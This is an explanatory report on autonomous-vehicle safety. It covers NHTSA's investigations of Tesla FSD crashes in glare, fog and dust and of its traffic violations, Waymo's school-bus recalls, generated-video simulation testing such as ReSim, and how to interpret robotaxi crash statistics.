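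The last step of the chain depends on the driver. In a 2025 email in the investigation file, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, objected to a new Tesla function that seemed to recommend FSD to drivers presumed to be drowsy. She was concerned it would encourage people to rely too much on a system that needs constant supervision. A drowsy driver would also be less able to respond to a sudden visibility warning.

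### The Arizona crash

On 28 November 2023 a Tesla Model Y using FSD was involved in a fatal crash on a motorway between Flagstaff and Phoenix, Arizona. The victim, 71-year-old Johna Story, had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident partly caused by sun glare. It was the first known pedestrian death linked to FSD, according to *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

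Accounts of the collision differ. IT之家 and NHTSA write that the Tesla hit the pedestrian. According to InsideEVs, it hit a Toyota parked at the side of the road, which then struck her. This matters for judging the sensors, because a parked car is a much larger target for cameras or radar than a person. InsideEVs also notes that it is unknown whether the Tesla's driver was watching the road.

Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. Her family's lawyer confirmed in June 2026 that they had settled, but neither side disclosed the terms. There will therefore be no public trial over what the cameras recorded or whether the car warned its driver. According to IT之家, Tesla says it has since updated its camera hardware and improved the software.

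### The federal investigation

NHTSA learned of many of the crashes through its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Tesla reported the Arizona crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day.

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a car using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One was the Arizona crash, and another caused a reported injury. The evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 cars.

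NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defined the suspected defect broadly, as a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately to" poor visibility. The agency also suspected that drivers did not realise they were responsible for deciding where and when it was safe to use the system. By 2026 NHTSA had narrowed the definition to a failure of the degradation detection system to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The case is therefore no longer mainly about whether FSD can drive through fog, and a camera-only system that still couldn't see could pass this test by warning the driver early enough.

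The investigation soon extended to robotaxis. Before Tesla's Austin service opened in 2025, NHTSA asked how the cars would handle glare, fog, dust, rain and snow, EVMagz reported. With nobody at the wheel, the software cannot hand control to a driver, so it has to slow down or stop the car itself.

Tesla answered NHTSA's questions, but hardly any of its answers are public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), submitted in December, asked for permanent confidentiality. It argued that competitors could use the information to improve their own systems and others could use it to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla's request covered an entire later response, so no public version exists. In December 2025, Tesla also sought confidentiality for data on 22 more incidents, and in March 2026 for another eight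 (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025, and its 2026 successor). Some of these 30 incidents may have been unrelated to visibility.

### What NHTSA found

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), after which it will either close the case or seek a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, including models from 2025 and 2026.

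NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation with the summary *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

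This last finding is the most relevant to the argument about sensors, because radar can measure the distance to a vehicle that cameras cannot see. But radar might not have prevented the crashes, since it did not prevent the two collisions with lorry trailers in Florida.

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and concluded that its updated degradation detection "may have affected" three of them if the cars had already had it. Electrek takes this to mean that the update would not have helped in most of the crashes. That reading is reasonable, but Tesla's wording is vague even about the three, since an earlier alert might have affected a crash without preventing it.

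When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it raised concerns about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated", but said it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency plans to analyse six later incidents, which may help show whether the newer version works better.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars don't give a crash rate, because NHTSA has not published how far those cars drove with FSD in fog, dust or glare. All 3.2 million are equipped with FSD, but some owners may rarely use it. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

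NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints for this case, whereas the inquiry into unexpected braking began with more than 300. Drivers easily notice when a car brakes for no reason, but they are much less likely to notice that its cameras have stopped seeing the road, unless something goes wrong.

### "Radar Saves Us" and photon counting

NHTSA sent Tesla its questions about alerts on 2 July 2026, in a letter containing 24 requests. Failing to answer fully could cost Tesla up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

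One NHTSA request concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had submitted in response to the first set of questions. The title attracted attention because Tesla had removed radar in 2021. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) said the request directed the investigation at that decision. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. It has asked for related emails, meeting notes and test records.

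The document is not public, and its title does not reveal its conclusion. It might describe crashes that radar prevented or would have prevented, or somebody at Tesla might have set out an argument in order to reject it. NHTSA has read the document and thinks it matters, which is some evidence that it discusses real weaknesses of cameras, but not that Tesla knew the cars were unsafe without radar.

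Another request concerns Tesla's remedy for glare. According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that it had made a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting", which eliminates the performance loss caused by glare. Musk said on the call that the software bypasses the image processor, which normally converts a sensor's raw measurements into a picture. Despite the name, this does not require a sensor that counts single photons.

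Using raw sensor measurements could help. A sensor may distinguish 4,096 levels of brightness, while a processed picture usually has only 256 per colour. Processing can merge a dark car and the slightly brighter road beside it into one shade, but a network that receives the raw values can still tell them apart.

But raw values cannot restore detail that the sensor failed to record, as in a saturated pixel. Flare also adds noise. If it adds 10,000 photons to a pixel, the random variation is at least 100 photons, so a difference of 50 photons between a pedestrian and the road is lost in that pixel's noise. The network can average over many pixels to recover a large object, but a small or distant one may still be lost. Tesla's claim that the method eliminates the problem therefore seems too strong, at least for a low sun directly ahead. The method would do even less against thick fog, where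 little light from the object reaches the camera.

NHTSA has asked which cars and software versions use photon counting, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash. It has also asked whether Tesla changed the thresholds for its visibility failsafes because of photon counting. A company that trusts its new input might make the system warn less often, and if that trust were misplaced, drivers would get fewer warnings in the conditions where they need them.

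Of the answers NHTSA has requested, simple measurements may be the most useful for the wider dispute. The agency has asked for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and how accurately FSD can measure their relative speed. It has also asked how long the system takes to recognise something obscuring the road after it first comes into view, and how much time then passes before the alert and the handover. These figures could be used to calculate whether a car travelling at a given speed could stop or warn its driver in time.

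The letter also asks whether Tesla's public statements match what the system can do. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla wrote that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. A driver who believes these claims has less reason to take over when visibility gets worse.

### Where the case stands

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the individual crashes and Tesla's software changes. Answers to the requests about detection distances, handover times and the yellow alert were still due on 12 August.

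As of early December 2026, NHTSA has not announced a recall or closed the case, and none of Tesla's answers to the July letter appear to be public. Electrek writes that the agency typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027.

Tesla has continued to change its software in the meantime. The release notes for version 13.2.1, from December 2024, mention better camera cleaning and handling of obstructions, and NHTSA has asked how these changes relate to the crashes. According to Tessie, Tesla promises smoother recovery from degraded operation in a 2026 release. Nedelea reports Tesla's claim that version 15 chooses more appropriate speeds in bad weather. Tesla has not published figures showing how much earlier any of these versions detects that its cameras cannot see.

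## Rare situations and tests in generated video

A driverless car also has to handle rare situations, such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. There are so many kinds of rare situation that a car meets one or another fairly often. Engineers call them the long tail, after the shape of a graph that ranks situations from most to least common.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation, and each occurs once in 10 million miles on average. A car would then encounter a rare situation about every 1,000 miles. A test fleet that drives a million miles would encounter about 1,000 of them, but would not encounter about 9,000 of the kinds at all. Encountering 90% of the kinds would take about 23 million miles, and a software update during that driving could change how the cars handle situations they have already encountered.

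### Not seen, misunderstood or mishandled

A car can fail in a rare situation in three ways:

- **Not seen:** the system does not detect the object, such as a stopped car inside a dust cloud.
- **Misunderstood:** the system detects the object but gets its meaning wrong, for example by treating a school bus that is letting children off as an ordinary parked bus.
- **Mishandled:** the system understands the situation but does the wrong thing, such as driving onto a railway crossing when the queue ahead leaves no room on the far side.

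A failure is clearly a sensor problem only when the system doesn't see something. Some of the crashes in glare, fog and dust that NHTSA is investigating are clear examples, because FSD never detected the vehicle ahead.

Even when a car fails to see someone, its choice of sensors may not be the reason. Near a school in Santa Monica, a student got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road between two vehicles. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. She was able to walk to the kerb. The Waymo had lidar and radar, but these detect little through a row of cars. A lower speed might have helped more, since a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 8 metres to stop from 17 mph and less than 4 metres from 10 mph.

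When an end-to-end network drives badly, it is hard to tell whether it misinterpreted the situation or responded to it wrongly. Even a correct output that a traffic light is red does not prove that the network used this information to drive.

### Red lights, wrong lanes and railway crossings

The largest public collection of such failures comes from a federal inquiry into FSD. On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE25012, which covers an estimated 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. By December, complaints had risen from 44 to 62, and crash reports under the Standing General Order had risen from 11 to 14. News coverage of the inquiry may have prompted some of the new complaints.

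Many reports concern red lights. In six crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit other vehicles. At least some of the cars had first stopped completely. Those cars had probably detected the light or the junction, so they seem to have followed the wrong signal or reacted to something else. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which also suggests a repeatable error in interpretation rather than a random failure of detection. NHTSA says Tesla has since addressed the problem there.

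In a similar number of reports, FSD entered an oncoming lane, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn onto a road despite wrong-way signs. In fewer reports, it went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight.

Lidar would probably have prevented few of these violations, because cars read lights and signs with cameras. A detailed map might have helped more, because it can record the direction of each lane and which signal controls it. If Waymo's cars make fewer of these errors, the reason may be their maps rather than their lidar.

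NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requests the information needed from Tesla to sort the crashes. For each crash, Tesla must provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should show how FSD classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether those classifications were accurate, whether they conflicted with map data, and what the car planned to do. If FSD classified a light as red and still planned to cross, the fault lay in how it handled the light.

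Tesla needed months to answer NHTSA's information request. In an extension request released by NHTSA (2026), Tesla wrote on 12 January that it still had to check 8,313 records by hand, at about 300 a day. Tesla had found these records with a keyword search, and many were unrelated, so the figure is not a count of violations. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for the last crash details to 17 April.

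The inquiry also covers railway crossings. In September 2025, Senator Richard Blumenthal and others asked for an investigation of near-collisions at crossings, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The problem persisted in August 2026, when the car journalist Lei Xing posted a video from a Tesla running FSD version 14.3.7, then the newest. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes the car approaching a crossing at 9 mph with the warning lights flashing and the train visible. The car slowed but then began to cross, and Xing had to brake. It was at least the third such case Electrek had documented that year.

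The weather doesn't seem to have blocked the cameras' view, so they probably captured the warning lights, but the video doesn't show whether the network misread the lights or ignored them. Lidar could have measured the distance to the train, but the lights are meant to stop a car before it has to react to the train itself.

### What Tesla's former labellers describe

Tesla employs data labellers to watch clips from customers' cars and mark what the software did well or badly. In May 2026 Reuters published interviews with nine former labellers and a former self-driving engineer. Reuters did not see the clips, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions.

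Three of the former employees described Teslas hitting animals at speed without braking. Two had seen drivers take over at the last second because FSD failed to recognise pedestrians on a crossing, and two others recalled near misses with children. These may be perception failures, and lidar might have helped with some of them. In another case, sunlight reflected from a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down.

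Other clips showed FSD failing to pull over for emergency vehicles or driving into roadworks. Five labellers said that particular teams worked on FSD's problems with school buses, and two had seen clips of it failing to stop for them. Fire engines and school buses are large and brightly coloured, so the system more likely misunderstood how it should respond to them than failed to see them. Speeding is usually a handling problem. One labeller said that cars often exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive mode called "Mad Max". NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that in October 2026 the agency began to assess a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. In that case, the software may instead have failed to understand when the lower limit applied.

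The interviews cannot show how often FSD fails, because Tesla gave the labellers clips selected for review. The labellers also may not have seen the worst failures, since managers restricted access to some footage. But several people independently described the same weaknesses, and two of these, railway crossings and poor visibility, also appear in federal investigations.

Labellers also described the work behind Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin. Two former employees said Tesla spent months filming the service area and labellers marked its traffic lights, signs and other features, although Musk had said in January 2025 that Tesla's general solution did not need high-precision local maps. The labelling staff in Utah doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch and worked mainly on Austin. One person said the team had trained the car for a restricted zone and that "You can't get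 creative outside of that."

If this account is right, it undermines the claim that the software could drive anywhere without a human, at least in mid-2025. A car with lidar would also benefit from practising on its routes, so the account is not evidence that cameras are insufficient. Four of the sources thought expanding safely could take years. Tesla has since opened in five more cities but has not disclosed how much preparation each needed.

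### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's failures at school buses show that extra sensors help little when software misunderstands a situation. All US states require drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on an undivided two-lane road to let children on or off. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Texas officials then counted at least 19 cases that school year of a Waymo unlawfully passing a school bus.

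Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December. The fault affected versions released from 20 August onward, which a new version replaced on 5 November. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* that there were no collisions and that the sensors for detecting people "remained fully functional" as the cars passed the buses. A car that passes a bus illegally can therefore still brake for a child it detects, which lowers the risk, but a child who steps out from in front of the bus may appear too late for the car to stop.

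According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused the Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts. But Education Week (2026) reports that on 19 December a Waymo in Austin drove past a bus with its stop arm out as a child prepared to cross. The safety engineer Phil Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully fix the problem.

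In a further case, on 12 January 2026, the mistake was partly human. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the case using preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. A Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car then sent a remote employee a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), it sent the query because other vehicles were passing the bus. The employee wrongly answered no, and the car drove on.

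Only the cameras could detect whether the lights on the bus were flashing. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo has since run tests with the school district to understand the lighting patterns of stop arms. Part of the problem may therefore lie in how Waymo's software interprets the camera images.

Human drivers also break these laws, an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States. Comparing their rate with Waymo's would require knowing how many stopped buses each encountered, and neither figure is available.

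### Replaying a drive and closing the loop

Former Tesla labellers told Reuters that each FSD update improved some kinds of driving and made others worse. A developer therefore has to retest old failures whenever the software changes, and waiting for them to recur on the road would be slow and dangerous.

In the simplest method, engineers replay a recording to the new software and compare its decisions with the human driver's. Every image is real, and thousands of clips can run in parallel. This works well for testing perception, such as checking whether a new version detects a deer that the old one missed.

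Replay is much less useful for judging driving, because the software's decisions don't change the recording. Suppose the human driver stopped at a railway crossing and the new software decides to continue. The next recorded image still shows the car slowing down. The software always decides from where the human driver was, so the test never shows what its first mistake would have led to. Replay also can't show how small steering errors build up, since the recorded car stays in its lane whatever the software does.

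In a closed-loop test, the software's actions determine what it sees next. If it brakes late for a train, the next images must show the train closer, so the test has to supply images that nobody recorded. CARLA, the simulator used in several of the sensor comparisons, draws them with computer graphics. Its scenes are easy to control, but they look artificial and somebody has to build them. A world model, such as the one comma.ai uses for training, can generate the images instead.

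### How a test in generated video works

Suppose engineers want to test whether a car would stop for a child who runs out from behind a parked van. A typical test has five steps:

1. **Choose a real clip.** Engineers select a few seconds from an ordinary drive past a parked van. These images show the world model the street, the light and the other traffic.
2. **Alter the event.** They add a child who starts running when the car is, say, 20 metres away. Depending on the simulator, they describe the change in words or specify the child's path.
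3. **Generate the camera views.** The world model produces the next images for every camera. Where two cameras overlap, the child must appear in matching places, or the software will misjudge the distance.
4. **Let the system react.** The driving software receives the images and chooses its steering and braking. A model of the car's mechanics calculates how the car moves, and the world model generates the next images from the new position. At ten rounds a second, an eight-second test needs 80 rounds.
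5. **Score the result.** Another program checks for collisions, near misses and broken traffic rules. Engineers can repeat the test with a faster child, a wet road or a lower sun.

Errors in generated video can accumulate because each new image depends on earlier ones. If a child in the video becomes blurred after two seconds, the model may turn the blur into a bush, and the driving software will then pass a test that no longer contains a child.

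Tesla's simulator, which Elluswamy presented in his October 2025 talk, is a network trained on video from the fleet. It generates the next images for all the car's cameras from the current scene and the car's next action. Tesla can rerun an old failure with new software, or take a recording in which nothing happened and add a hazard, such as a car cutting in. The simulator can also run fast enough for a person to steer through the generated streets. Tesla does not appear to have published measurements of how well results in the simulator predict driving on real roads.

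Waymo introduced its own world model in February 2026, based on Genie 3, a general world model from its sister company Google DeepMind. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the scene or describe an event in words. The model generates both camera images and lidar data, because Waymo's software needs both. This makes simulation harder for Waymo than for a camera-only developer, since the images and lidar data must be consistent for every object. But Waymo can also use what Genie 3 learned from ordinary video to generate lidar data for events its cars have never encountered.

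### Why safe driving is poor training for a simulator

A world model learns what usually follows an action, but recordings contain few dangerous actions. Human drivers almost always stop at a red light, so in nearly every clip of a car entering a junction, the light is green. If the driving software then runs a red light in the simulator, the model may turn the light green, because that is the most likely explanation for a car entering the junction. Similarly, if the software accelerates towards the car ahead, that car may speed away. In both cases, the test would miss the software's mistake.

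*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) addressed this problem by adding dangerous driving to the training data. The training set had about 4 million clips from public driving videos, 85,000 from NAVSIM, which records the cars' exact paths, and 88,000 from the CARLA simulator. Some of the CARLA clips came from a competent automated driver, and others from a car whose steering and speed the researchers chose at random, so that it sometimes crashed or left the road. The model could use the real video to learn what streets look like and the simulated clips, only about 2% of the total, to learn what happens after bad driving.

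ReSim is built on CogVideoX, a model that generates video from text. It takes a planned path and nine images from the front camera, and generates four seconds of video at ten images a second. Like other diffusion models, it learns by removing noise that the researchers added to real videos. When there is little noise, it can remove it by averaging neighbouring images, without learning how things move. The researchers therefore increased the share of training on very noisy videos from half to two thirds.

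They also added a penalty for wrong movement. If xᵢ is the model's internal description of a real video at moment i, and dᵢ is its prediction, the penalty is

L_dyn = Σⱼ Σᵢ (1/s)·‖(dᵢ₊ⱼ − dᵢ) − (xᵢ₊ⱼ − xᵢ)‖²

The first bracket is the predicted change over j steps, and the second is the real change. The researchers compared moments up to four steps apart and used s, the average amount of movement, to keep the intervals comparable. A video now receives a penalty if a pedestrian moves too slowly, even if every image looks realistic.

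The ReSim paper tested whether the model's generated video followed the requested path by estimating the car's path from the video and comparing the two in 540 scenes from Waymo's public dataset. The average difference was 0.86, compared with 1.89 for an earlier model called Vista and 1.18 for ReSim trained without CARLA. Real video had a difference of 0.58, so part of the difference comes from the measurement itself.

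These paths all came from competent drivers. There was no real video to compare with for dangerous paths, so the researchers asked people which model's video looked more realistic and followed the path better. They clearly preferred ReSim's videos, but while people can judge whether a crash looks plausible, they can't tell whether the car would have stopped half a metre sooner.

### Using the simulator to choose a plan

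A second experiment tested whether ReSim's videos could help choose the better of two driving plans. Yang and colleagues trained a separate network on CARLA videos to score a video for collisions and other faults. The plans came from two driving networks: TransFuser, which uses cameras and lidar, and LTF, its camera-only counterpart. In each of 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes, one of these networks failed and the other succeeded. ReSim generated a video of each plan, and the car followed the plan whose video scored higher.

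| Method | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always LTF (cameras only) | 47.2 |
| Always TransFuser (cameras and lidar) | 47.7 |
| Choice using Vista | 59.2 |
| Average of the two plans | 66.8 |
| Choice using ReSim, trained without CARLA | 69.7 |
| Choice using ReSim | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 |

The scores of the two networks add up to 94.9, and a perfect choice scores 94.2, so the worse plan in each scene scored less than 1 on average. ReSim scored 74.1, so it chose the better plan in roughly 78% of the scenes, well above the 50% expected from a coin toss and the roughly 63% implied by Vista's score. Vista did worse than averaging the two plans. But a simulator that picks the failing plan in about one difficult scene in five, as ReSim does, is not reliable enough to certify a car.

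ReSim's closed-loop tests are also more limited than the five-step example. The driving network plans a four-second path and receives new images only after ReSim has generated all four seconds. At 50 km/h the car covers 56 metres in that time, so it could not react to a child who appeared after one second. The paper shows closed-loop driving from two starting scenes but does not measure performance. It lists slow video generation as a main limitation and leaves training a driving network inside ReSim to future work.

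### Long-tail benchmarks by sensor

The scores on the 300 difficult scenes imply that TransFuser, which uses cameras and lidar, and LTF, its camera-only version, each succeeded in about half of them. TransFuser did better in some scenes, but LTF did better in about as many. The selection left out scenes in which both networks failed, and some of those may have contained rare objects that cameras could not detect. Still, the result does not support the idea that this network needed lidar for difficult scenes in particular.

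On the complete NAVSIM test, the differences between methods are again larger than the effect of lidar. Yang and colleagues also used ReSim as a driver by generating video of the next four seconds and using a converter to turn it into a path. With only a front camera, this scored 86.6, compared with 84.0 for TransFuser, which also uses lidar. The converter scored 90.8 when given the real future video, so even perfect prediction would not have reached 100.

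Benchmarks for rare driving situations seldom compare sensors. Waymo's WOD-E2E, released in 2025, contains 4,021 clips of situations that each make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. It scores planned paths by how closely they match paths that human raters preferred. The dataset supplies images from eight cameras but no lidar, so researchers can use it to compare how camera-based planners handle rare events, but not to test whether lidar would help. Because it replays recordings, a planner's decisions don't change what happens next in a clip.

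### What a simulator has to prove

Simulated tests can count as evidence of safety only if the developer shows that the driving software reacts to generated images as it does to real ones. One way is to generate a copy of a recorded drive, run the software on both versions and compare its decisions. A copy that looks perfect to a person may still contain small flaws that change what the software does.

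The simulator must also get the consequences of bad driving right. Developers can check this against staged events on a test track and recordings of real crashes, provided they keep these out of the training data. A stricter test is to use the simulator to predict how often a new software version will need intervention in a certain situation, then compare the prediction with the rate in supervised road driving. If the developer trains the driving software in the simulator, some tests should use a different simulator, because the software may have learned to exploit the first one's flaws.

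Even an accurate simulator supplies only part of a crash rate. If situation i occurs rᵢ times per mile and leads to a crash with probability cᵢ, the total rate is

R = Σᵢ rᵢ·cᵢ

Simulation can estimate cᵢ, the chance of a collision in a given situation, but rᵢ, how often that situation occurs, has to come from real driving. If a child runs into the car's path once every 500,000 miles, and the simulated car hits the child in 2% of tests, the calculated rate is one collision every 25 million miles. If children actually run out three times as often, the rate is one every 8 million miles or so. The calculated rate also leaves out collisions in any situation that nobody thought to include, however dangerous that situation is.

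For a camera-only car, the hardest failures to simulate may be those in which the camera doesn't capture a hazard. Video models learn to produce clear, plausible pictures, so they may show a recognisable pedestrian where a real camera facing a low sun would have recorded only white. Developers therefore need to reproduce saturation, flare and noise as the car's own cameras record them, and check the result against real images taken in the same conditions. Otherwise simulated tests may reveal when the car misreads a scene or makes a bad decision, but miss the failures for which radar or lidar would matter most.

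## What crash records show

The number of crashes a company reports depends partly on how many cars it runs, so the count alone does not show how safely those cars drive. By June 2026, Waymo had reported about 697 crashes involving its driverless system and Tesla 18, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running*. But Waymo had about 3,000 cars on the road, while Tesla had a few dozen.

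A valid comparison of automated and human driving needs the miles driven by each, the same definition of a crash for both, similar roads and conditions, and enough crashes to rule out chance. Public comparisons involving Tesla usually lack at least one of these.

### The federal reporting order

Most public crash data on automated driving in the United States come from NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order. It requires companies to report a crash if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For supervised systems, the order covers crashes in which someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle had to be towed (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). For driverless systems, it also covers much less serious crashes.

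Crash records for autonomous vehicles can include small incidents. According to a September 2026 report, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists the incident as a collision with a fixed object, with a minor injury and hospital treatment. If a human driver had hit the same pothole, the incident would probably not appear in any crash statistics.

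The order does not require companies to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to collect both figures, along with road types and operating conditions. In their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), they also asked for reports of cars nearly hitting pedestrians, illegally passing school buses or blocking emergency vehicles. NHTSA has described the order as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies, but companies and their critics use the data for comparisons anyway.

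### What Tesla blacks out

Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports on its supervised systems, about 85% of the industry's total. Lambert thinks this is partly because Teslas drive more miles with such systems than any other make. Teslas also send crash data to the company automatically, so Tesla learns of crashes that another carmaker might miss.

Tesla asks NHTSA to treat most of the content of its crash reports as confidential business information. Lambert found that Tesla had blacked out the description of the crash in 99.9% of its reports. It also hides the software version and whether the system was meant to work on that road. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota hide almost none of their descriptions.

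Some fields remain public, including the city, month, car model, speed before the crash and time of day. Lambert uses these to match reports to accidents in the local news, and he published two matches on 31 August 2026. *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* describes a Model 3 that had stopped in a live motorway lane in Florida for reasons state troopers could not explain. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* describes a case in Mesa, Arizona.

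*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes that killed Tesla drivers. On 6 October 2025, at about 9.25 pm, a lorry in Florida struck a Tesla and pushed it into a second lorry, killing the Tesla's 43-year-old driver. On 31 October, just after 3 am, a Ford pickup in Arizona hit the back of another Tesla, whose driver also died. Both Teslas were 2020 models. Tesla's reports give their speed as 0 mph and confirm that a driver-assistance system was on.

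Either car may have braked for something that was not there. It may also have braked because its driver had fallen asleep or become ill, since Tesla's software slows a car to a stop if the driver ignores repeated warnings. The hidden description might show which happened, and the hidden software version might show whether the system was FSD or the simpler Autopilot. Without them, the two deaths cannot count as evidence for or against driving with cameras. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that by November the matching had linked three more fatal crashes to Tesla's reports.

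### One robotaxi crash per 57,000 miles

Tesla's robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in Austin in roughly their first eight months, all with human safety monitors on board, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) puts the distance driven by mid-January 2026 at an estimated 800,000 miles. That is about one reported crash every 57,000 miles.

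Fourteen is a small number, and a fleet with exactly the same safety could have had 10 crashes or 19 by chance. The Poisson distribution describes this kind of variation. If a fleet should have μ crashes on average over some distance, the probability that it has exactly k is

P(k) = μᵏ·e^(−μ)/k!

The 95% range contains the averages that could plausibly have produced 14 crashes. If the true average, μ, were 7.7, the chance of 14 or more crashes would be 2.5%, and if it were 23.5, the chance of 14 or fewer would be 2.5%. The true average therefore probably lies between 7.7 and 23.5 crashes per 800,000 miles, or between one per 105,000 miles and one per 34,000. This range accounts for chance but not for errors in the estimated mileage.

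Gioino compares the result with Tesla's figure for the average American driver, one minor collision per 229,000 miles, although the two numbers measure different things. A human driving 800,000 miles at that collision rate would have had about 3.5 collisions, so the robotaxis appear to crash four times as often. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since even the low end of the robotaxis' range is more than double the human figure.

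### Why the human figure does not fit

The largest problem is the definition of a crash. Tesla counts a minor collision only if the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h, or 5 mph, within 150 milliseconds. In two of the five crashes that Gioino describes from December and January, a robotaxi reversed into an object at 1 or 2 mph. Neither would normally reach Tesla's threshold. The third, a collision with a heavy truck at 4 mph, might not either. The fourth, with a fixed object at 17 mph, clearly would. In the fifth, a bus hit a stationary Tesla. If only half of the 14 crashes met the threshold, the robotaxis would have had seven such crashes against an expected 3.5, a difference that chance could explain.

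The figure of 229,000 miles is also an estimate. Tesla explains on its safety page that it estimated how often American vehicles have major collisions, then assumed that their ratio of minor to major collisions is the same as for manually driven Teslas. That ratio is about three to one, so one major collision per 699,000 miles becomes one minor collision per 229,000 miles.

Robotaxis also drive mostly in cities, where crashes are more frequent. Manually driven Teslas have about 40% more minor collisions per mile off highways than overall. TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter* gives Tesla's human baseline as 178,000 to 229,000 miles per collision, and the lower figure is probably for city driving. Using that figure raises the number of collisions expected of human drivers from 3.5 to 4.5.

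Fault is harder to allow for. Other drivers caused many of the robotaxi crashes, as Tesla's supporters point out, but human baselines also include drivers who were hit through no fault of their own. Removing blameless crashes from only the robotaxis' total would make the robotaxis look too good.

The safety monitors bias the comparison in Tesla's favour because they could stop the car, and the software alone might have crashed more often. Correcting for the threshold and for city streets would make Tesla look better, while correcting for the monitors would make it look worse, and nobody outside the company has the data to make all three corrections. The early figures are compatible with robotaxis being somewhat worse than human drivers, and perhaps with their being about as good.

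### The count since January

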